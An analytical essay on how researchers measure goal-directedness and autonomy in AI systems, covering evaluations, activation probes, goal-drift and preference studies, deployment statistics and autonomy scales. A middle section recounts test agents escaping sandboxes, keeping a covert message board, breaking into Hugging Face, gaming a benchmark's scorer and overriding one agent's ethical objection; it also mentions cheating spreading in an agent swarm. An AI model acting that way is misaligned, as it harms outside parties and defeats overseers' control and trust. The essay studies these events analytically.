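When the mouse makes more than one decision, many patterns of behaviour can have the same success rate. MacDermott and colleagues use the most random of these patterns, so that the prediction assumes nothing about the mouse except its goal and its success rate. Entropy measures randomness, so they call the result maximum-entropy goal-directedness.

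A mouse that runs away from the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.53. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely it is that the mouse's behaviour toward the cheese is accidental. They point out that a minus sign would distinguish the mouse that avoids the cheese from the one that seeks it.

The bits add up over a series of decisions. A thermostat that checks the room every minute, with only one of its two settings right each time, can score 60 bits an hour for keeping the room at 20 degrees. A high score therefore can't be the threshold for making one's own decisions, although it is good evidence that the goal fits the behaviour.

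The observer also has to choose which things in the world the goal could be about. Any deterministic system gets the highest possible score if its goal can be to act exactly as it does, which is the problem McGregor and colleagues found with the stopped clock. MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a language model on the text it writes would therefore tell us little. They avoid the problem by scoring effects, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, but an agent that pursues something the observer left out will get a misleadingly low score.

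The score also doesn't separate ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's choices can affect next week only through the state of things tomorrow, the agent will score at least as high for goal-directedness about tomorrow as about next week. This helps anyone watching for long-term plans, because signs of them should appear early. But it also means that a high score for acquiring money, for example, doesn't show that the agent wants money for its own sake.

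### Ability and effort

MacDermott and colleagues tried their measure only on small grids, and they warn that computing it may be intractable for anything much larger. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, developed a test that works on language models. They wanted to separate effort from ability, since a model that fails at a task may be trying hard and simply be bad at it. They therefore define goal-directedness as

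(actual result − random result) / (best result the model is capable of − random result)

Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Picking blocks at random gives 15 cm on average. The model could reach 17 cm if it used all its skill, but it builds a 16.5 cm tower. It gains 1.5 cm over random choice out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 0.75. A less skilled model that could reach only 16 cm, and does, scores 1.

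To find out what a model is capable of, Everitt and colleagues first tested it on each part of the job separately. They then simulated how well it would do on the whole job if it performed every part as well as it had in isolation. There were four jobs, each with three to five simulated blocks:

| Job | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks with an unreliable ruler and build the tallest two-block tower |
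| Cognitive effort | Work out from given heights how to make two towers as equal as possible |
| Plan and execute | Build those two towers, though one action in five goes wrong and bits of Wikipedia interrupt |
| Combined | Do the same without being told the heights |

"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full marks for goal-directedness, but most models did not use all of their ability. The most common failing was taking too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower without doing so.

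The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the test measures a fairly stable trait. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, but not to the level it was capable of.

The method assumes that a model makes a full effort on the small parts. If it doesn't, the researchers will underestimate its ability and overestimate its effort. In a comment on *GDM paper*, Everitt and Shah's forum post about the work, a reader objected that the method applies only to jobs that divide cleanly into parts, and agreed with another reader that the test already looked saturated. Since then, developers have replaced all eight models with much more capable ones.

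Everitt and colleagues measured effort only toward the goal in the prompt, which is the more important limit when asking whether machines make their own decisions. They note that a model might also have picked up other aims in training, such as keeping its answers short, and that these could compete with careful measuring. A model with strong aims of its own might therefore score lower than one with none. A score of 1 shows that the model used its full ability on the task it was given, which is closer to diligence than to autonomy.

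### Looking for goals in activations

A model's internal workings might show whether it has other aims if its behaviour can't. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) trained a classifier (a program that learns to sort examples into groups) on a language model's activations (the numbers its network computes while processing text).

To train their classifier, Xu and Rivera needed examples of more and less goal-directed systems, but there is no agreed set. They used how often a system is rewarded as a substitute. If only a few situations bring any reward, a system has to look many steps ahead to reach one, whereas frequent rewards allow it to be short-sighted. They therefore made two versions of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, by training it further on school mathematics problems. One version got feedback on every word or part of a word it predicted,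 and the other got feedback on only one, picked at random from each text. The classifier had to identify the version from its activations.

It also worked on models trained on a different set of mathematics problems, with accuracy above 70% for the version with full feedback, compared with 50% for guessing. It placed models that got feedback on ten words per text between the two extremes.

This shows that a model's training leaves detectable traces, which is far from showing that the model has goals. Both versions of Llama were learning to predict the next word, and getting feedback on fewer of the words doesn't obviously require more planning. Xu and Rivera also report that a similar classifier, for a simulated taxi game, failed a test. When they changed 70 or 80 of a taxi's actions at random so that it got stuck in loops, the classifier rated it about as goal-directed as before. They acknowledge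 that without a ground truth it is hard to say what such classifiers detect.

### The mouse with no cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that none of these methods measures an objective property. Some of their objections are technical, and they say these would be easy to address.

One example is a mouse in a maze that has no cheese. No path leads to cheese, so wandering at random works as well as any strategy, and a careless definition would count any mouse as pursuing cheese perfectly. Maximum-entropy goal-directedness gives this mouse a score of zero, because assuming that it wants cheese doesn't help predict its behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest score available, so all behaviour is equally goal-directed. That seems to misread the scale, on which zero means no evidence. Everitt and colleagues'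 formula has more trouble here, since it divides zero by zero. But a mouse might be searching hard for cheese that it wrongly believes is there, and a score of zero wouldn't reflect that. An experimenter could deal with this by putting some cheese in the maze or finding out what the mouse believes.

It is harder to decide how finely to specify a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it may not come if it can only eat the cheese tomorrow. An experimenter can test each of these possibilities by changing the cheese or delaying when the mouse can eat it, but there will always be further distinctions that nobody has tested.

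In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching any of several squares on a grid, and the best policy was to go to the nearest ones. As they added more rewarded squares, the agent's goal-directedness score for the real goal fell, because almost any competent route would now succeed. When they instead used an algorithm to find the goal that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent behaved as if its goal were to reach only the nearest squares.

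Better mathematics won't remove this problem, because somebody has to decide which goals to compare. But it is less serious than Rajcic and Søgaard suggest. A woman who goes out for coffee may never have decided whether tea would do, but she still wants a drink. Her goal is partly vague, and a measurement can leave that part undecided and still be right about the rest.

A different difficulty is that the diagrams MacDermott and colleagues use can't represent two decisions that each depend on the other. In their example, two mice can both smell the cheese, and each watches the other while deciding where to go. If they are competing and one sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Game theorists have methods for such cases, but the work grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, and the methods assume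 a lot about what the mice know.

This problem can be partly fixed. If each mouse can react only to the other's previous move, the circle becomes a sequence, which the diagrams can represent. The amount of computation required is still a problem, and it matters for language-model agents that work alongside people and other agents. But a quantity can be real even if calculating it takes too much computation, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves remark that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

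They object to methods like Xu and Rivera's because different systems, or different parts of one system, could pursue the same goal through quite different internal mechanisms. A goal may also lie partly outside the system, as when a mouse finds cheese by looking for something yellow, without knowing that it is cheese. To show the difficulty in practice, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and used classifiers to try to tell from the networks' weights which task each had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about agents, because the networks only sorted points into groups and the classifiers used raw weights instead of activations.

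Rajcic and Søgaard would keep these measurements, but they ask researchers to state their assumptions. They also recommend watching how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations with several agents. In their view, a score measures how well a system fits the model used to describe it. Goal-directedness would then depend on the choice of frame, as agency does for Abel and colleagues.

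### A map inside the model

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what an agent believes, which would help with the case of the mouse that hunts for absent cheese. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, they had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through grids of up to 15 by 15 squares to a goal square. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time.

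In open grids, every step the model took was good, but in the most maze-like grids only about two thirds were. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, as one would expect if the model was responding to the task and not to the look of a particular layout. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs.

Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the now useless key. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were toward it. They suggest that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. If so, nothing in the prompt called for this pull toward the key, and presumably no designer intended it. But it looks more like a distraction than a purpose, because the model got nothing from the key and nearly always went on to the goal.

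Arghal and colleagues trained a classifier on the model's activations to find out how it represented each square of the grid. The resulting map was imprecise, with roughly 70% of squares identified correctly and the model and the goal placed within about two squares of their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many of the model's errors came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

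That is a sensible way to credit a failing agent for trying, but the figure needs some caution. There are only four possible moves and often two of them are good, so a wrong move will sometimes fit an inaccurate map by chance. In nearly all conditions, the model's moves also fitted the real grid better than they fitted the decoded map, which is odd if the map shows what the model was acting on. The researchers attribute this to having picked one exact square for the goal from a blurry map.

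They also tried to decode the model's plans. After the model had reasoned, a classifier predicted its next move correctly 66% of the time. Before it had reasoned, another classifier predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

It is harder to show that the model uses the information that the classifiers can read. When Arghal and colleagues altered activations to move the goal, the model's choices changed only if they altered all the layers at once, in particular places. *Representation Without Control* (2026) warns more generally that information can be readable in a network without affecting what the network does. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* therefore proposes tests that intervene on a system to distinguish a mechanism that stores a goal from the mere appearance of one.

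The warning also matters for policy. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose that regulators cap a model's agency, using classifiers that read its activations and controls that adjust its persistence and independence. They have not yet tested the idea. If what the classifiers measure doesn't govern the model's behaviour, capping it would do little to limit the model's agency.

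### Keeping a goal under pressure

If an agent has a goal, it should keep pursuing it beyond the next message. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing ones. The best-performing agent, which used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly through more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but every model drifted to some degree.

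In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models. Each agent ran a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders put pressure on it to reduce emissions. Over 30 rounds, all the models except the oldest, GPT-4o-mini, kept pursuing profit.

The researchers then had the newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had already let drift from its goal. The instructions still said to maximise profit, but several models continued in the wrong direction, and some that seemed to recognise the right goal failed to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across all variations of the test. The other models' commitment to the goal looks shallow, since another model's earlier mistakes could undermine it. This suggests that they took their goal partly from the pattern of earlier actions.

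Some of the drift was probably misunderstanding. GPT-5-mini failed to fully correct its drift under one set of instructions, but succeeded once the researchers spelled out that the budget included shares the fund already held. This confusion would have looked like a change of goal to an observer who scored only the investments.

In another version, Menon and colleagues changed the instructions halfway through, telling an agent that had been pursuing profit to cut emissions instead. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 went on pursuing profit. Claude did switch when its extended reasoning was turned on, so it had more likely failed to register the change than adopted profit as its own goal.

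The ideal agent in these tests keeps its goal until the instruction changes, and then drops it. A system with no attachment to any goal would do the same if it were good at following instructions, so we could learn from a perfect record that the agent is reliable, but not whether it has purposes of its own.

### Preferences nobody asked for

To look for such purposes, researchers have to let the model choose. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between pairs of tasks and then do the one they chose. Earlier studies had mostly asked models what they would prefer, without requiring them to act on their answers.

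The models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative and of similar length. This gap was wider in more capable models. The models also tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear. Based on the size of the effect, a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar harmless one only about one time in seven. More capable models were more consistent, in that they less often preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A.

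Wang and colleagues also studied what they call leisure. They let the models write about anything, then wrote questions that would call for the same kind of writing and mixed these with real questions from the website Quora. Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to every other kind.

Wang and colleagues argue that many of these preferences are emergent, meaning that the goals of training don't easily explain them. Developers often reward models for doing tedious work, for instance, so an aversion to it is surprising. But outsiders know little about how companies train most of these models, so a preference that seems emergent may still come from training in a way they can't see. Training also makes some kinds of text especially likely. This alone could explain the leisure result, because a model would produce those kinds of text when left alone and pick the questions that call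 for them.

One should check that a model's choice stays the same when trivial details change before reading a purpose into it. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compares 30 models on choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. With delays of one to five years, models from several families often changed their answer when the two options appeared in the opposite order. Wang and colleagues found a similar bias toward options in one position in several models, and corrected for it. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's ranking of its options is fairly stable, but that the strength of its preferences isn't.

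A stable ranking is some evidence of a disposition that no user put there, which a high score for an assigned goal cannot provide. It still falls well short of a purpose. People who want something usually take trouble to get it and return to it after an interruption, while these models only had to pick one of two tasks. Wang and colleagues came closer to testing for this when they gave each model 20 sessions of free time, with a command line and a web browser, to do whatever it liked. But the models were still responding to an invitation, and every session started on a fresh system and lasted at most ten turns, so a model that had begun something it cared about could not have gone back to it.

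## What agents in use show

People usually give agents work rather than free time, and the companies that run the agents record how long they work unattended. These records show how much operational autonomy agents have in practice, and why, but they can't show whether an agent has purposes of its own.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions with the company's Claude models, many of them through Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software. Anthropic timed each turn from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps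 because the number of users doubled and people returned from the holidays to smaller, better-defined jobs.

The longest turns lengthened smoothly, without jumping whenever Anthropic released a better model. This suggests that the model's ability was not the only cause, and that users were also coming to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious tasks while the product itself improved. Turn length also depends on how fast the model produces text. One Claude model has a fast mode that is 2.5 times as quick, so a ten-minute turn spent entirely on writing would take four minutes, even though the model would make the same decisions.

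Anthropic compares these times with an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. This figure describes how hard a task is for people, not how long the model runs, but Anthropic still concludes that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. The comparison is already old. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

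### Trust and default settings

Claude Code normally asks its user to approve each action, but users can let it approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used the tool about ten times.

Experienced users seem to give the agent more autonomy if we count approvals, but less if we count interruptions. Anthropic suggests that someone who checks every step has little reason to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. Experienced users may also be attempting harder tasks. Either way, an increase in interruptions doesn't show that an agent has lost autonomy.

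Claude also stops of its own accord to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. About 35% of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches, and 11% were to get approval before acting. Anthropic describes this as Claude limiting its own autonomy, but adds in a footnote that stopping to ask is in a sense a form of agency. An agent that never asked would have more operational autonomy but probably worse judgement. However, Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and product features may also prompt questions, so the stops are weak evidence that Claude governs itself by its own standard.

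Anthropic had Claude review nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on it. Claude rated each action from 1 to 10 for how independently the agent seemed to be operating. Automatically sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6, while moving reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 2.9. The ratings are rough, but the order makes sense because people leave an agent alone when little can go wrong. A high score may therefore reflect the job more than the agent.

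Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together produce the autonomy we see in practice. If the company made automatic approval the default, Claude Code would become more autonomous without any change to the model.

### Research without help

OpenAI's records cover longer tasks. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied greatly with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

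Better models probably explain much of the increase, but the researchers choose which tasks to hand over. If they stopped giving agents the kinds of task that always failed, the success rate would rise even with the same model. A success rate measures ability as well as autonomy. An agent that works alone for three hours has the same operational autonomy whether its result is good or useless.

OpenAI's research agents had a lot of freedom in how they did their work but little in choosing its goals. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. By mid-August, the company's research staff were getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from agents for every day a person worked. Yet high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote, and people still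 set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had asked them to. OpenAI gave its account the following month in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The agents were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to find a weakness in a piece of software and use it to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and intended them to have no internet access and no contact with agents working on other tasks, but they gained both. During training in May, agents had found a way to leave one another messages in a shared internal system. OpenAI erased the messages when it rebuilt that system in early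 July, but within days agents had set up a new message board.

Some agents then looked for answers on outside services. Over several days they broke into Hugging Face's servers and obtained login details and a limited amount of private data. They later gained control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. About 1,200 agents were involved between 7 and 13 July, according to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Most of them ran an unreleased research model, but agents running another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated part of the attack.

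Some of the tasks may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating. But some had read online that the test also checked whether an agent had used the intended weakness, and they told other agents. OpenAI's version had no such check, so days of further hacking didn't raise any agent's score.

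### Malfunction, obedience or decision

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* calls the episode a systems problem more than an alignment problem, meaning that the controls around the agents explain more of what happened than the agents' aims do. There is a good case for this. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses for its public products, and its monitoring of the reasoning that agents write out before they act did not cover these tests. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In late May, one internal team had noticed an agent using the message board, but the leaders who dealt with the problems in early July didn't know what it meant.

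The failed controls explain how the agents got out, but not why they acted as they did afterwards. The agents looked for answers, and then for ways to get those answers accepted, rather than acting at random. Their behaviour can still fairly be called a malfunction in the sense that they ruined a test meant to measure hacking skill. The cleaning robot that hid dirt under the rug malfunctioned in the same sense.

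Fernández-Macías (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, calls the agents' behaviour "obedience, not rebellion". He defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own ends, and argues that the agents broke out only to serve an assigned goal more perfectly. Cochrane, writing in Information Age, takes a similar view of AI agents in general. Nearly everything the agents did makes sense only in light of the test.

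The agents weren't just obeying their instructions, though. One wrote that its task was to attack the target software, "not external HF", and some of the others carried on anyway. The assigned task was to find the answer in a particular way, but many agents already had the answer and acted as if they wanted a scorer to accept it. OpenAI found that similar cheating had increased during training and that training had reinforced it. Fernández-Macías could therefore reply that OpenAI set this goal too, but only in the loose sense that a company sets whatever goals its training happens to produce.

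Some agents moved further from their tasks, collecting access and login details that might be useful to the group. One wrote that its original task had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". OpenAI lists agents adopting one another's goals among the causes of the incident. These goals came from other agents, not a person, although the agents probably wouldn't have had them without the original test.

The best evidence that the agents made decisions is that those in similar positions did different things, and nobody at OpenAI made the choices for them. Some read the message board and left, and one of these wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." One agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access and invited objections, and another rejected the idea. A third agent stopped because it thought an action was unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent wrote "GO" and gave it six minutes.

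That may be enough to show a decision about means. It's weaker evidence of settled values, since two runs of the same model can behave differently by chance or because they have read different messages. An agent that drops its objection because of a two-letter message from an unknown peer doesn't seem to have held it very firmly, though people also give in to pressure like this, so the objection could still have been real. Nothing here shows that an agent had a goal it would have kept pursuing if the test had been removed.

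### What intentional language adds

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents as secret "civilizations" that rose and fell inside OpenAI. *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) reports that Anil Seth, who devised the G-autonomy measure, called Patel's account "dangerously misleading" because it describes the agents in human terms. *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’* (Salvaggio, 2026) makes the broader complaint that the AI industry reads intentions into whatever its models do.

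The philosopher Raphaël Millière disagreed with Seth. He argued that intentional language compresses the pattern in the agents' behaviour and yields testable counterfactual claims. The idea of compression is close to Dennett's account of real patterns, and the incident shows how it might work. The short sentence "They were trying to get a scorer to accept their answers" covers searches, messages and break-ins by a large number of agents. It also implies that most of them would have stopped if they had learned that the scorer checked only the answer. Someone could rerun the test in a secure setting, tell half of the agents this, and see whether those agents stop.

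Seth's objection seems right about some intentional words but not all of them. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* quotes Patel's phrase "giddy with excitement", and it is hard to think of an experiment that could test whether the agents were giddy. Salvaggio's example is less clear. He criticises Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who thought the hacking was part of a general strategy to understand how the models would be graded. That is a claim about intentions, but OpenAI's records can provide evidence for or against it, and they do show agents repeatedly reasoning about the grader.

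A description that doesn't mention intentions can also be short and make predictions. One such description is that training reinforced certain ways of probing a computer system, and the model repeats them in surroundings like those of its training. After the incident, OpenAI tested how readily a model would attack the infrastructure around it during ExploitGym tasks. The tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and supporting software it has in ChatGPT. The training description would lead us to expect this drop, but the intentional description also fits, because the agent may learn more from the new instructions about what people want from it. Telling agents about the scorer would be a better way to test the two descriptions against each other, since it would leave the agents' surroundings almost unchanged.

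This model breaks into things a hundred times as often in one setting as in another, so it is also misleading to describe this behaviour without naming the setting. Similarly, Claude Code works alone for longer with some users than with others.

### The model, the run or the swarm

So far, "the agents" has meant individual runs of a model, each with its own task and its own record of what it has done. But no single run carried out the whole break-in at Hugging Face. In an October interview in *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), Christian List discusses whether a swarm of runs like this can itself be an agent.

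List says that an agent must represent its surroundings, have goals, and be able to interact with its surroundings to pursue those goals. A group with the right kind of organisation, such as a company, can meet these conditions, and List calls the Roman Catholic Church one of the oldest surviving group agents. A crowd flowing through a public space doesn't meet them, even if it moves in patterns that nobody in it planned. He thinks companies and states were the first artificial agents, so experience with them offers at least a template for AI.

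Asked whether the incidents of 2026 were early signs of group agency, List called them scary but intellectually fascinating, and brought up the way in which pooling judgements can improve them. In the 1990s the political scientist Nicholas Miller took the multiple-choice exams of students at the University of Maryland and marked an imaginary student who always gave the most common answer. This student did much better than the real ones did on average. Condorcet's jury theorem explains why. If three people each have a 70% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

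0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784,

and the figure approaches 1 as more people join.

The imaginary student is not an agent, so a group can be more capable than its members without being an agent. The theorem also fits the swarm badly because the agents' mistakes weren't independent. They read one another's messages, and a false belief about the scorer spread among them.

The swarm meets List's three conditions better than a crowd does. The message board held a shared record of what agents had discovered, which later runs could use. Agents divided up the work, and when one asked the others to hold off while it prepared the next step, at least some of them did. The swarm falls short mainly on goals, because some agents worked for the group, some pursued their own tasks, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. One complained that others were blocking its work and ignoring requests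 to pause. When a company's departments disagree, there is usually some procedure for deciding what the company will do. The swarm had little to settle disagreements except which agent posted next. By Shea's standard of unity of purpose, it was at best a weak example of an agent.

Import AI (2026) describes another swarm, in an experiment where Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on mathematics problems. Some learned to cheat, cheating suddenly spread, and other agents began trying to counter it. Describing this swarm, too, as having a single goal would mean ignoring either the agents that cheated or those that opposed them.

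More than one unit can qualify as an agent at once. *Hierarchical Agency* points to agents made up of other agents, such as a corporation with its departments and the people in them. In the break-in, a single run is the best candidate for having made a decision, because individual runs refused or went ahead. The model is a weaker candidate, because it is a set of numbers that does nothing until somebody runs it, and its runs acted differently from one another. But the model is what OpenAI has to retrain, because the runs got their shared tendencies from it. Only the group carried the project through, since agents could continue work that others had left unfinished.

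The choice between measuring single runs and measuring the whole group also affects the results. Anthropic times each Claude Code turn separately, and has no reliable way to link requests from other companies' agents into a single session. If a hundred agents worked in turn for half an hour each, leaving notes for the next, the records would show a hundred short runs, even though the group had worked unattended for 50 hours.

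List also discusses what he calls responsibility gaps, where nobody can trace a harm to a particular person. The law partly closes such gaps for companies by making the company itself liable, so a court can take its money. That remedy would not work on a swarm, which has no money. In this case, though, OpenAI chose the test, the sandboxes and the reduced safeguards, so there is a company to hold responsible whether or not the swarm was an agent.

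## Where engineers and lawmakers have drawn the line

Engineers and lawmakers have to decide who supervises a machine and who is liable for its mistakes before there is an agreed definition of autonomy. Some of the lines they have drawn depend on facts about the machine, while others assign responsibility for it, and it isn't always obvious which are which.

### From the seabed to the road

Many scales of machine autonomy go back to a study of underwater robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and mechanical arms, and described ten levels of sharing the work with a computer. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time.

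From level 7 to level 9 the computer does the whole job. It always reports back at level 7, reports when the person asks at level 8, and reports when it judges that the person should know at level 9. These levels differ only in reporting, so a robot could move from 7 to 9 without doing anything differently under water. At level 10 the computer also decides whether to do the job at all. Sheridan and Verplank thought that nobody yet knew how to build a fully autonomous undersea robot.

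The best-known scale today is the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) scale for cars. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) summarise its six levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. At Level 0 the driver does everything, and at Level 1 a single automated system helps. At Level 2 the car combines several automated functions, but the driver must stay engaged. At Level 3 the car handles all the driving under certain conditions, with the driver ready to take over. At Level 4 it needs no driver under those conditions, and at Level 5 it needs none anywhere.

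The boundary between Level 2 and Level 3 depends on who has to watch the road. A car is at Level 2 if the manufacturer tells the driver to watch throughout, and at Level 3 if the manufacturer lets the driver look away until the car signals for the driver to take over. Two cars with the same sensors and software could therefore keep to their lane on the same motorway equally well but be at different levels. A buyer can still learn something about a car from its level, because a manufacturer would be reckless to let drivers look away in a car that couldn't cope.

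### The Defense Science Board's objection

By 2012, the US armed forces had spent much time and money on levels of autonomy. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), by a Defense Science Board task force of retired officers, technologists and academics, called the effort counter-productive. The task force argued that the levels describe a machine when they should describe how a person and a machine share the work. It thought that Sheridan had offered a vocabulary for who is doing what at a given moment, and that military planners had misread this as a series of stages for vehicles to progress through.

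A reconnaissance drone might take off by itself, follow a route drawn by a pilot, and fly home by itself if it loses radio contact. While it is flying itself, an analyst on the ground may do all the interpretation of its video. No single level of autonomy describes the whole flight, or even one minute of it.

The task force thought this mistake had led programmes to pursue more independent computers while neglecting the screens and controls that let operators see what the computers were doing. The armed forces had to fill the gaps with staff, and it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single air patrol by uncrewed aircraft. The task force wanted designers to ask instead who makes each decision, from the pilot up to the mission commander, how that changes between take-off and landing, and what trade-offs each piece of automation involves. For example, software that finds the best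 route in expected conditions may perform badly in unexpected ones.

The following year, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues continued the argument in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* by splitting autonomy into self-sufficiency, the ability to cope without help, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than they were allowed to. A failure would have cost so much that a large team of engineers directed them closely. Other machines have more freedom than they can handle. A single scale can't rank a capable machine under close control against an incapable one that nobody supervises.

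These arguments work well against giving a vehicle one number, but less well against using levels at all. A designer could give each task its own level at each stage of a mission, and SAE's Level 4 already applies only under stated conditions. Hood also rejects levels, but because he thinks real autonomy is all or nothing, whereas the task force thought one number obscured too much variation.

The Defense Science Board report counts any capability as autonomous if someone has delegated it to the machine. Under this definition, a drone that could already land itself would gain autonomy when its operators first let it do so.

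### Two scales for AI agents

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the car scale to AI agents. Their six levels measure how much a system depends on its principal, the person or people it acts for. At A.0 it can act only as the principal dictates. At A.3 it can do most tasks independently but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. At A.4 it can do everything in certain circumstances, and at A.5 everything without oversight. They put a Waymo driverless car at A.4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, at A.3 when it had tools.

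AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, also gets A.3. Nobody helps it choose a move, but people have to start and end its games and deal with technical faults. It would presumably score higher if its task were only to choose moves. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate the ability to generate new goals on a separate scale, so a system can reach A.5 without having goals of its own.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* names its five levels after the role of the user:

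1. As an operator, the user plans the work and the agent helps on request.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares the work and can take over the agent's part.
3. As a consultant, the user gives advice while the agent leads.
4. As an approver, the user steps in only when the agent is stuck or about to do something consequential.
5. As an observer, the user can only watch, or press an emergency off-switch.

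Take a coding agent that can repair most faults in an online shop's software but needs a programmer's judgement on the hardest ones, such as what to do about refunds that failed halfway. The shop could use it in three ways:

| How the shop uses the agent | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* |
|---|---|---|
| It suggests code while a programmer plans the repair | A.3 | Level 1 |
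| It plans and makes the repair, but asks before changing the live site | A.3 | Level 4 |
| It does everything, and the programmer can only watch or switch it off | A.3 | Level 5 |

The middle column doesn't change because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define their levels by what a system *can* do, and this agent's abilities are the same in every row. They also say that deployment can change a system's profile, so someone could reasonably place the first arrangement lower. The scales differ most in the last row. An agent that mishandles refunds cannot do everything without oversight, so it falls short of A.5, but it is at the top of the other scale because no one is able to help it. The shop's owner should worry about this combination, which Bradshaw and colleagues call over-trust.

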